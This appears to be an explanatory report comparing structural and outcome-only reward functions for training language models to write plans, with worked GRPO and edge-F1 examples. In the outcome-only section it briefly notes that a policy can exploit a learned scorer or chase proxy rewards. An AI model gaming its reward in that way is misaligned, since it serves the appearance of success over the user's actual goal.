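# Hierarchical reward functions for training language models to plan: structural rewards and outcome-only rewards

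## Plans, outcome rewards and structural rewards

A language model plans a task by writing down the steps needed and the order in which they must happen. Developers can train this skill with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and a training rule makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. The simplest reward records only whether the task succeeded. A hierarchical reward function evaluates the attempt at several levels, often in a fixed order, and combines the results. It may check that the plan is well formed, then that its steps depend on each other correctly, then that the final result is right. Researchers disagree about which of these levels should earn reward, and much of the disagreement is about how much reward a good plan should earn when the task fails.

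### How a language model writes a plan

A model that books travel or repairs software does so by calling tools, which are programs such as a search engine or a calculator. Some agents choose each call after reading the result of the previous one, while others write the whole plan before running anything. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) describes a planner of the second kind. A prompt guides the model to break a request into tasks, give each task's inputs, and mark every task that needs another task's output. If an input is the result of an earlier task, the model writes a placeholder for it. Two independent searches can then run in parallel while a later task waits for both.

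Such a plan can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows join the steps and no path leads back to its own start. An arrow means that the later step needs the earlier one's result. The graph is written as ordinary text. *OrchDAG* (2025) represents it as a list of tasks, each with four fields: an identifier, a tool name, the tool's inputs, and the tasks that this task depends on.

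Suppose a user asks for a weekend in Lisbon for two people, for under 800 euros. A trip planner could do this in five steps. F searches for flights, H searches for hotels and W fetches the weather forecast. The budget step, B, adds up fares and room prices and picks a combination under the limit. The last step, I, writes the itinerary and schedules museums for the rainy day. The arrows between steps are F→B, H→B, B→I and W→I. No arrows point into F, H or W, so all three can start at once. These five steps and four arrows form the reference plan, a stored plan that the trainer treats as correct. Other plans could also be sensible. For example, a traveller who hates rain might look at the forecast before choosing a hotel.

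A plan for this trip can go wrong at five levels.

| Level | What the check needs | How the trip plan can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The plan parses | A parser | The list of tasks breaks off before its closing bracket |
| The plan has no cycle | The arrows | H→B and B→H both appear: the budget waits for the hotel price, and the hotel search waits for the money left over |
| The plan can be executed | The list of tools and their inputs, or a trial run | H calls a tool that does not exist, or gives no check-in date |
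| The dependencies are right | A reference plan, or other knowledge of what each step needs | W→I is missing, so the itinerary step starts before the forecast arrives |
| The result meets the request | The request and the finished itinerary | The trip costs 950 euros |

A structural reward scores the form of the plan: its validity, steps and dependencies. An outcome reward depends only on the bottom row. Failures in the top three rows usually make the task fail too. For example, if a hotel search and a budget step each wait for the other, neither can run. Dependencies are less closely tied to the outcome. A plan with a needless arrow W→H runs a little slower and does not match the reference, but it can still produce a good weekend. A plan with the right four arrows still fails if F searches the wrong dates. How far structural rewards can be trusted depends largely on how common those two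 cases are.

### Executable plans and valid plans

The field of automated planning has precise terms for describing tasks and plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning task by its possible states, the available actions, a transition function γ that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. An action is applicable in a state if γ gives a next state for it. A plan a₁, …, a_T is executable if each action is applicable in the state reached by the actions before it. A plan is valid if it is executable and its last state s_T belongs to G.

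An action is applicable when its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, are true. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual formalism, in which each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. For example, a truck can drive to London only if it is in a city with a road to London. If it drives there from Paris, "in London" becomes true and "in Paris" becomes false. If the package was supposed to go to Madrid, the plan is executable because the drive was applicable, but it isn't valid because it misses the goal. The flight search for the wrong weekend fails in the same way.

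Because the rules are explicit, a program can do all the checking. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) runs three tests in order: every line must parse as an action, each action's preconditions must hold in the state the earlier actions produced, and the goal must hold at the end. A plan that fails any test receives no reward. The tests don't compare the plan with a reference plan, so a correct plan that nobody had thought of passes.

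How often an executable plan also reaches the goal varies a lot from model to model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 40 solvable tasks. With direct prompting, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45% of the tasks but reached the goal in only 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to reason first, wrote executable plans for 80.0% and reached the goal in 77.5%. Checking only executability would have been almost as good as checking success for GPT-4o, but it would have passed nearly twice as many Flash-Lite plans as reached the goal. Neither model was trained on a reward for executability in this experiment, and such a reward could widen the gap between executability and success.

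These older models do not produce long reasoning, and their scores are little guide to what the best systems can do. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning tasks, against 234 for the strongest conventional planning program. GPT-3.5 had solved none. But all these tasks came with a complete formal description of the actions and the goal. The Lisbon weekend and most of the jobs that people give to agents have no such description, so a trainer has to decide what to check.

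### From rewards to updates

In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, a rule for choosing the next output, and one complete attempt at a task is a rollout. A trainer samples several rollouts of the same request, and a checker gives each one a reward. The trainer then turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its comparison group. A positive advantage makes that rollout's tokens (the word fragments the model outputs one at a time) more likely, and a negative advantage makes them less likely.

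Much current work does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the group's own average as the expectation. For rollout i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation.

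Take four rollouts of the Lisbon request under an outcome reward of 1 for a trip that meets the request and 0 for anything else. One succeeds. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure, their average is 0.1875, and its square root gives σ ≈ 0.433. The successful rollout therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some implementations divide by three instead of four when averaging the squares, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with this convention, and that a small constant in the denominator guards against division by zero.)

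For right-or-wrong rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) writes the advantage of a success as √(wrong/right) and that of a failure as −√(right/wrong), where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of successful and failed rollouts in the group. One success in a group of sixteen has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces rare successes. This is desirable if the policy has found a good plan but less so if it has guessed, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the counts of right and wrong rollouts.

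It also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. Suppose one of the failed Lisbon rollouts searched flights, hotels and weather correctly, but its budget step left out the second traveller's fare. The three correct searches get the same −0.58 as the budget step. Working out which steps caused the failure is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, argues that it gets worse as tasks get longer. Agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns or more, and under a single final reward, dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 get the same penalty as the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* already contained a finer variant, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

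### When every rollout fails

If all four Lisbon rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every numerator in the formula is then 0, so all four advantages are 0 and the reward does not change the policy. GRPO therefore treats a rollout that missed the budget by ten euros the same as one that never produced a readable plan.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, call this an all-fail group. A group in which every rollout succeeds is equally uninformative, though the policy has less to learn there. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often either happens. If the policy succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate, that is 81% of groups of four and 66% of groups of eight. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608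 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share at 44% for groups of eight, including problems the model always solves.

An outcome reward on a hard task is the standard example of a sparse reward, which is rarely nonzero, whereas a dense reward frequently gives partial credit. Sparse rewards seem to be associated with poor results. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. It is hard to tell from this correlation whether sparse rewards cause poor performance, since a weaker model will also have no correct rollout on more problems.

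The simplest response is to discard groups that give no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra prompts and keeps only those with both right and wrong answers. This saves computation, but the policy still learns nothing from the tasks it cannot do. Hou and colleagues instead use a stronger model to pick a point in a failed rollout and propose a few short continuations from there. The policy then finishes the task itself several times and trains on the proposals that led to at least one success. Among software-repair tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model had initially failed, it came to solve 18.9% with this method, compared with 8.1% under plain GRPO. The method's only reward is still pass or fail, so all-fail groups do not by themselves prove that structural rewards are necessary.

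Where someone can specify the structure, structural rewards address the same problem with fewer resources. Suppose that, of the four failed plans, one does not parse, one contains a cycle, one draws two of the four reference arrows and nothing else, and one draws all four but overspends. A plan must first pass a validity gate to receive any reward, and its reward is then the share of reference arrows it contains. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages are about −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51, so the group now provides a training signal.

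This push trains the model to imitate a plan that failed, and it is nearly as strong as the +1.73 that a real success received earlier. Shrinking the structural reward would not weaken it, because if every reward in the group were a hundred times smaller, σ would be a hundred times smaller too and the advantages would hardly change. They would shrink under Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by σ. The push helps only if better-formed plans lead, some updates later, to trips within budget.

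### Levels in the reward and levels in the policy

The word "hierarchical" has an older use in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where the agent itself makes decisions at several time scales. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews this approach. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal or skill that lasts for many steps, and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions. This can make exploration and credit assignment easier, because the agent can trace a failure to one of a few large decisions before it looks for the faulty action. However, a decomposition that does not suit the task can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour.

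*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a single language model. At every turn the model writes whether to keep or switch its current subgoal, what the subgoal is, and which action to take. Training estimates separate advantages for the three decisions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reaches 97.4% success on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 83.3% on WebShop, a shopping simulation. These results are 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points above the best earlier method. The rewards still come from the environment, and nobody scores the form of a plan. A trip planner of this type might set the subgoal "find a room under 300 euros", make six searches for it, and receive no reward until the user has a weekend that fits the request.

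In this report, a hierarchical reward function is one that scores a plan at several levels. The policy it trains can still be flat, with one model writing one plan. Either the reward or the policy can be hierarchical without the other, and some systems have both. For example, *Beyond ReAct* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner with a reward that penalises malformed plans before comparing the rest with a reference, then hands the finished plan to a separate model, GPT-4o, for execution. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) uses "hierarchical reward" differently, for a pair of reward functions, one for the high-level policy and one for the low-level policy.

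Most training experiments on these rewards use models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the 671 billion of DeepSeek-R1, which was not the strongest planner that Corrêa and colleagues tested. Researchers working in that range hold four views on what to reward. The first is that only the final outcome should count, because a model may learn to pursue any other signal for its own sake. The second is that, where reference plans are available, a plan should be scored by how closely its graph matches the reference, so that getting three of four arrows right earns more than getting none. The third is that rules alone should check the structure, which requires no reference plan and does not penalize an unusual plan that works. The fourth is that the reward should depend on execution instead of the written plan, with the agent rewarded as it completes steps along the dependency graph.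 Some versions of this do so through potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) explains that such shaping can slow learning but leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions.

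## The case for rewarding only the final outcome

Researchers who would reward only the outcome start from what the user wants. Someone who books a weekend in Lisbon wants a trip that fits the budget, and probably doesn't care how the plan behind it was structured. The outcome is also often easy to check, since a program can add up the fares and room prices and compare the total with the 800-euro budget. Scoring the plan takes more work because someone has to write a reference plan or a set of rules, and either can be wrong. A plan that checks the forecast before choosing a hotel would lose reward for departing from the reference plan, even if it led to a better weekend. On this view, every added reward component is a proxy for success, and training pushes the policy towards the proxy wherever the two differ.

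### DeepSeek's reasons

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known defence of this view. The team used GRPO to train a 671-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without first showing it worked solutions. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and nobody scored the content of the reasoning. The team suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its answers also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work.

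The reward combined accuracy with an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between two markers. The format reward is an undemanding structural reward, so the total reward did not depend only on the outcome.

Guo and colleagues also tried process reward models, neural networks that score each intermediate step, and give three reasons for dropping them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned scorer learns to exploit it, and retraining the scorer takes computation and complicates training. Guo and colleagues add that these models are good at picking the best of several finished answers, and that the team's failure with them does not prove the approach cannot work.

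Only some of these objections apply to structural rewards for plans. Each step in a plan graph is a separate entry in a list, so it is clear where a step begins. A parser and a cycle check are fixed programs, so there is no neural scorer to retrain, although a policy can exploit a fixed rule too. The objection that applies most strongly is that steps are hard to judge. Whether the itinerary needs the forecast depends on the trip, and a program can determine this only by consulting a judgement that someone made earlier.

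DeepSeek also found that adding a simple rule-based reward can lower performance. The first model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the team trained its successor with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Performance fell slightly, but the team kept the reward because people prefer text they can read. The reward used no learned scorer, and there was no obvious cheating. The policy was optimising two things and did slightly worse on the one the benchmarks measured.

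Later work has eased two limits that Guo and colleagues reported. Early in their project, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and gains appeared only at 32 billion and above. This limit matters for planning research because most planning experiments use models below that size. However, a later run of about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The second limit was that DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools such as search engines, but other teams soon applied outcome rewards to models that do.

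A third limit is that the method needs a reliable check of the outcome. DeepSeek had none for tasks such as writing, where it relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A program can check whether the Lisbon trip costs less than 800 euros more easily than whether it makes a good weekend, so an outcome reward for a good weekend is also a stand-in.

### Learning to search from right answers

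Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The model reasons in text and, when it lacks a fact, writes a query between two markers. A program runs the query and inserts the results, and the model continues until it answers or runs out of permitted actions. The reward is

r = EM(predicted answer, stored answer)

where EM, for exact match, is 1 if the two strings agree and 0 otherwise. The model earns nothing for searching, for writing good queries or for keeping to the format. The training update also skips the retrieved passages, since the model did not write them.

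The team tested the method on seven question-answering datasets, four of which require the model to combine several facts. The average relative improvement over systems that retrieve text without this training was 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one. So the outcome reward was enough to teach fairly small models to search usefully. We can't tell from this comparison whether also rewarding good searches would have taught them more, because nobody trained that version.

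Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their trained model already followed the format well. They still described the format in the prompt, and whenever the model produced neither a query nor an answer, the system inserted a sentence telling it to rethink. Their reason for omitting the reward does not apply to a planner that often writes unreadable plans. They leave more complex format rewards to future work.

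### What outcome data can reveal about steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the usual argument for step rewards is weaker than it seems. The argument is that one number for a long attempt carries much less information than one number for each step.

Suppose each step has a true reward that depends on the current state and the chosen action, but the trainer has only stored attempts with their total rewards. The trainer can look for step rewards whose sums match the totals:

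r̂ = argmin_r Σ (r(τ) − R)²

Here τ is an attempt, r(τ) is the sum of the candidate step rewards along it, and R is its recorded total. Let J(π) be the true expected total of a policy π, and J_r̂(π) the total that the fitted step rewards predict for it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π, π_off) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / N )

where H is the number of steps, N the number of stored attempts, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions, and π_off the policy that collected the data. The sign ≲ hides a constant. A trainer can therefore fit step rewards on half of the data, use them to label the other half, and pass the result to any offline method that needs step rewards.

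The term C(π, π_off) expresses the data-coverage assumption as the largest factor by which π is more likely than π_off to reach some state and take some action there. Naive analyses use the same ratio for whole attempts, which can be exponentially larger. For example, suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, π_off chooses by coin flip, and π always chooses the right option. If the state records only which step comes next, C(π, π_off) is 2, while the ratio for whole attempts is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

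The smaller factor is enough even though errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. The fit might overrate a flight search by 0.3, underrate a hotel search by 0.3, and still match the total. But if many flight searches lead to the same state, and many hotel searches follow from it, the errors would have to cancel in every combination. This is possible only if the error is the same for every flight search, and an equal error does not change which flight search looks best.

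This reasoning applies only if different histories can lead to the same state. For a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far, so different histories always give different states. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the favourable ratio here essentially reduces to the ratio for whole attempts. A trip planner could come closer to the favourable case if its state recorded only the chosen flights and the money left. But someone would have to decide what the state should record, and that takes some of the structural knowledge that outcome rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

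The theorem also doesn't solve exploration. If the stored attempts never contain a step that a good policy needs, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If every stored attempt failed, as in the all-fail group, all the totals are 0 and a reward of zero for every step fits them perfectly. Long tasks are also a concern. The upper limit on the number of attempts needed grows with H³, so going from ten steps to a hundred multiplies it by a thousand, though the number actually needed may be much lower.

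Jia and colleagues also study a popular way to derive step rewards from outcomes, in which a policy is run many times from an intermediate point and the successes are counted. The success rate after an action is its Q-value, and subtracting the success rate before the action gives its advantage. They prove that rewarding advantages leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes, regardless of which policy is used for the runs. Rewarding Q-values, however, can lead to a worse policy.

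Suppose the current policy succeeds in 40% of its attempts overall. After searching for a package holiday, it succeeds in 60%, whatever it does next. After searching for flights and hotels separately, it succeeds in only 20% because it usually gets the budget step wrong, but a correct budget step would raise this to 90%. Adding the Q-values gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the package and 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 for the separate searches with a correct budget step, so the worse route earns more reward. Adding the advantages gives 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for the package and −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5 for the separate searches. The better route now earns more because the intermediate success rates cancel out.

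### Dividing the outcome's credit by level

If step-level signals can come from outcomes, a trainer can respond to poor credit assignment without rewarding the form of the plan. Peng and colleagues do this for the subgoal-setting agent described earlier. Their method learns two estimates of future reward. V_high(s) applies when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) when it is pursuing subgoal o. The basic quantity for an action at turn t is

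δ_t = r_t + γ·V_next − V_low(s_t, o)

where r_t is the reward at that turn and γ discounts later rewards. V_next is V_low at the next turn, or V_high if the subgoal ends there. The action's advantage is a discounted sum of these differences up to the end of the subgoal. For the subgoal itself, the method treats the whole stretch as one big step: it takes the reward collected along the way, adds the discounted V_high at the end, and subtracts V_high at the start. The advantage of a subgoal then combines this difference with those of later subgoals. The decision to switch or keep the subgoal has the advantage

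A_switch = (q − β) · (V_high(s) − V_low(s, o))

where q is 1 for switching and 0 for keeping, and β is the policy's current probability of switching.

The Lisbon agent, for example, might spend six turns looking for a room under 300 euros. At that point, its expected reward is 0.3 if it keeps this subgoal and 0.5 if it switches to a new one. It switches with probability 0.2, so its average expected reward is 0.34. Switching therefore has an advantage of +0.16, and keeping the subgoal has an advantage of −0.04. Training makes the agent more likely to abandon the search, even though nobody has judged whether "find a room under 300 euros" was a sensible subgoal.

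Peng and colleagues prove that the resulting update is correct on average if the two value estimates are exact and the calculation uses full returns. They also show, under simplifying assumptions, that the action advantages are no noisier than those of a method without levels. Real value estimates are never exact, so the experiments matter more than the proofs. On ALFWorld, a household simulation, their 7-billion-parameter model passed an 80% success rate after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed roughly 140.

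Part of the improvement comes from the prompt that asks for subgoals. To measure this, the team gave the same prompt to other training methods, including GiGPO, which compares individual steps taken from the same state as well as whole rollouts. These are the ALFWorld success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Ordinary reason-and-act prompt | Prompt that asks for subgoals |
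|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | not tested | 95.3% |

PPO gained 13.1 points from the prompt alone. With the same prompt, using separate advantages for each level scored 4.2 points higher than GiGPO, averaged over three runs, but GiGPO's own results varied by 3.6 points. I would therefore put less weight on the exact formulas than on the model learning to use subgoals at all. The model had a format to fill in, and outcome rewards taught it to do so usefully. It switched subgoals often at first, but later kept each one for several turns.

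Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Then Action*, use outcomes to score the plan itself. Their model first writes a short plan for a mathematics problem and then solves the problem. For each problem the trainer samples several plans, and several attempts under each plan. If s_i is the share of correct attempts under plan i, then

plan reward_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

total reward = outcome reward + β · plan reward + format reward

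A small τ exaggerates the differences between plans, and β sets the weight of the plan reward. The method also trains on the attempts it uses to score the plans, so it needs no more rollouts than GRPO.

Take two plans with four attempts each, three of which succeed under plan A and one under plan B. With τ = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the plan rewards are 0.88 and 0.12. With β = 0.5, and leaving out the format reward, the advantages come to:

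| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | +1.12 | +0.50 |
| Failed attempt | −0.50 | −1.12 |

Under a plain outcome reward, every success would get +1 and every failure −1. The plan reward reduces both the penalty for failing with a good plan and the credit for succeeding with a poor one.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method averaged 58.46 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.81 for GRPO. Removing only the plan reward lowered the average to 54.56, so the plan reward accounts for essentially all of the gain. The gain over GRPO was 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9 for Qwen3-14B, but only 0.5 for Qwen3-8B. Raising the plan reward's weight, β, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 54.97, about the GRPO score, so even a plan reward based entirely on outcomes can hurt performance if it is weighted too heavily.

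Dou and colleagues tested short written plans for mathematics problems, not plans made of tool calls. The success rate also depends on the solver as well as the plan, so a vague plan for an easy problem scores well. The plan reward adds nothing when every attempt in a group fails, because all the plans then score the same.

### Using success to select training data

A terminal reward can also decide which attempts the model should imitate. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Policy Optimization*, argue that a single pass-or-fail result is too weak to guide updates across a long task but is a reliable way to sort good attempts from bad ones. Their model generates new attempts, a filter keeps the successful ones, and the model trains on the enlarged collection:

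D_{k+1} = D_k ∪ {successful attempts from round k}

This is the last of three stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that stronger models wrote. A model such as DeepSeek-R1 produces successful attempts, which GPT-4o then expands and summarises. In the second, the model trains on new synthetic tasks that gradually get longer. The team tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The average success rate rose from 44.88% to 80.60% after the first stage, 85.24% after the second and 88.16% after the third.

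The filter therefore added about 3 points on average, and most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models. The filter helped most on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where it raised success from 83.6% to 89.6%. DeepSeek's results are also consistent with a large benefit from imitation. A 32-billion-parameter model that Guo and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. For a small planner, access to a good teacher model may matter more than the choice of reward.

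Wang, Ji and colleagues overstate their filter's benefit when they say that it avoids the credit assignment problem. The filter stops correct steps in failed attempts from being penalised, but the model still imitates every step of a successful attempt, including three pointless hotel searches before the useful one. They also report that GRPO brought only marginal improvements in their experiments, whereas in Peng and colleagues' tests it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success from 14.1% to 85.4%. The starting models may explain the difference, and Peng and colleagues' result is a reason not to dismiss outcome-based updates on long tasks.

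### The objection from graph theory

Filtering and policy updates are more alike than this contrast suggests. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that a basic policy-gradient update, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, has the same loss function as imitating the successful attempts in the current batch. PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods. In this analysis, the benefit of policy gradient comes from exploration, because as the policy improves, it finds correct plans that were not in the original data.

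The theory treats planning as finding a path through a graph. Each node is a state, such as an arrangement of toy blocks, and each arrow is a legal move from one state to another. These arrows differ from those in a plan graph, which show dependencies. The model receives a start and a target and must write a valid path between them. The main experiments use a random graph of 100 nodes and a single-layer transformer, which is tiny for a language model. Other experiments use a graph built from the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld.

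With an outcome reward and no other term in the loss, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. But the variety of its answers kept shrinking, even after it had stopped making mistakes, until it produced only one path for each pair. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that the policy's expected distance from an even spread over the valid moves never decreases during this phase. This is because a correct path becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it, and nothing counteracts this by favouring the correct paths it didn't sample. Accuracy on new pairs eventually fell as well. A trip planner trained this way might always search flights before hotels, and do badly on a request where the hotel is the hard part.

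The proof does not apply exactly to GRPO because it assumes that every success adds its full reward to the update. GRPO gives zero advantage to a group in which all rollouts succeed, so the drift should stop on tasks the policy always solves, but it can still occur on tasks with mixed results.

A common remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a strength λ. At the stable point, the probability of each move that the policy still uses is proportional to

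q_base · exp(p/λ)

where q_base is the starting model's probability for the move and p is the probability that the move belongs to a valid path. If two moves are equally good and the starting model chose them 90% and 10% of the time, the ratio stays at nine to one. The penalty thus preserves whatever variety the model began with. It also limits how far the policy can improve on a poor starting model, and in the experiments a larger λ meant more variety and lower training accuracy.

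Q-learning poses a bigger problem for the outcome view. This different method learns a score for each move equal to its immediate reward plus the best score available afterwards. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, with an outcome reward, all moves short of a given target have the same score at any stable point. An illegal move brings no immediate penalty, and because scores depend only on the current node and the target, later scores don't reflect the mistake. In the experiments, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs.

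They then replaced the outcome reward with a reward for each step:

r = 1 if the move reaches the target, minus 1 if the move is illegal

Now the score of a move to an intermediate node converges to 1 if the move is legal and the target is reachable from there, to 0 if only one of these holds, and to −1 if neither does, so the model has recovered the graph. All good moves score 1, so the model still produces varied paths. Accuracy on new pairs was significantly better than with policy gradient. The method also worked when it learned from attempts generated by the starting model instead of the current one.

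This is good evidence that step rewards can matter, but it doesn't overturn the case for outcome-only training of language models, which mostly relies on policy gradients. The step reward here also tracks success unusually closely. Any path that reaches the target without an illegal move is a success by definition, so a policy can't collect the full reward and still fail. Designing such a reward requires a complete list of legal moves, which exists for Blocksworld but not for the Lisbon weekend. A weekend plan can match a reference plan or follow a partial set of rules and still cost 950 euros.

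## The case for scoring a plan against a reference graph

Some researchers accept that a plan can match its reference graph and still fail, for example by producing a weekend trip that costs 950 euros. They score the match because rewarding only success gives a weak planner very little to learn from. Comparing two graphs also requires no tool calls, so a trainer can score a thousand travel plans without querying a flight search.

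Language models seem to find it harder to link the steps of a plan than to choose them. *TaskBench* (2023), a benchmark for planning with tools, reports that scores across all models were about 20 points lower for the links between tools than for the choice of tools. A model will often include a weather forecast in a trip plan but fail to link it to the step that should use it.

### Valid plans first, then correct arrows

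On this view, a planner should learn to write valid plans before it gets any reward for good ones. In *ComfyUI-R1*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an early version of this design to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write workflows for ComfyUI, a program in which users generate images by connecting blocks. A workflow with a format error, a broken structure or an invented block gets a negative reward. A well-formed workflow gets a positive reward that depends on whether it contains the right blocks. After supervised training and GRPO, 97% of the model's workflows had a valid format, compared with 41% for the model it started from.

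Wei and colleagues extend the idea to the arrows. Their function is "fail-fast", which means that it stops at the first serious error:

1. A plan that does not parse gets −10.
2. A plan with a cycle gets −10.
3. A plan with a disconnected part, such as a step with no arrows, gets −2.
4. Any other plan gets 5 × edge F1, plus a bonus of 5 if it is identical to the reference plan.

Edge F1 measures how well two sets of arrows agree. Suppose the planner draws n arrows, the reference has m, and c arrows appear in both. Precision is c/n, the share of drawn arrows that are correct. Recall is c/m, the share of reference arrows that the planner found. Edge F1 is their harmonic mean:

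F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (n + m)

The Lisbon reference plan has the arrows F→B, H→B, B→I and W→I. A planner that reproduces it has an edge F1 of 1 and earns 5 + 5 = 10. If the planner leaves out the weather step W, its three remaining arrows are all correct, so precision is 1, recall is 3/4, F1 is 0.857 and the reward is 4.29. If it keeps W but draws no arrow from it, the plan is disconnected and earns −2. These last two plans give the user the same trip, because neither uses the forecast in another step.

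Now suppose the planner draws W→B instead of W→I, sending the forecast to the budget step. This can work well, because the budget step can choose a hotel near the museums for a wet weekend and pass the forecast on with its choice. But only three of the four arrows match, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and the plan earns 3.75. So a workable plan that uses the forecast earns less than one that ignores the weather.

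The bonus means that small differences from the reference plan can sharply lower the reward. Adding a needless arrow W→H lowers it from 10 to 4.44, although the only effect on the user is a short delay. Other errors don't lower the reward, because Wei and colleagues define a plan's nodes as tools and its arrows as data dependencies. A plan that searches for flights on the wrong dates can still earn the full 10.

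### What the training changed

Wei and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the many reference plans they needed. The model composed workflows from a library of 4,535 tools and then wrote a user request to fit each one. Because a request might not capture everything in its workflow, DeepSeek-V3 then planned again from the request alone, and this second plan became the reference. The team does not describe anyone running the plans.

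The planners were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate 3,000 examples. The team then applied GRPO to about 630 tasks, having removed those that the model always or never solved. The results for the 8-billion-parameter planner on 500 hard tasks were:

| Agreement with the reference plan | Supervised training | Supervised training, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.295 | 0.319 |
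| Edge precision | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| Edge recall | 0.654 | 0.641 |
| Edge F1 | 0.657 | 0.659 |
| Node precision | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Node recall | 0.896 | 0.873 |

The gain in exact matches is 12 plans out of 500. Exact matches also rose for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter planners, and for all three sizes on easy tasks. Wei and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning corrects structural errors, citing consistent gains in edge F1. But on the hard tasks, edge F1 barely changed for the largest planner and fell from 0.627 to 0.621 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

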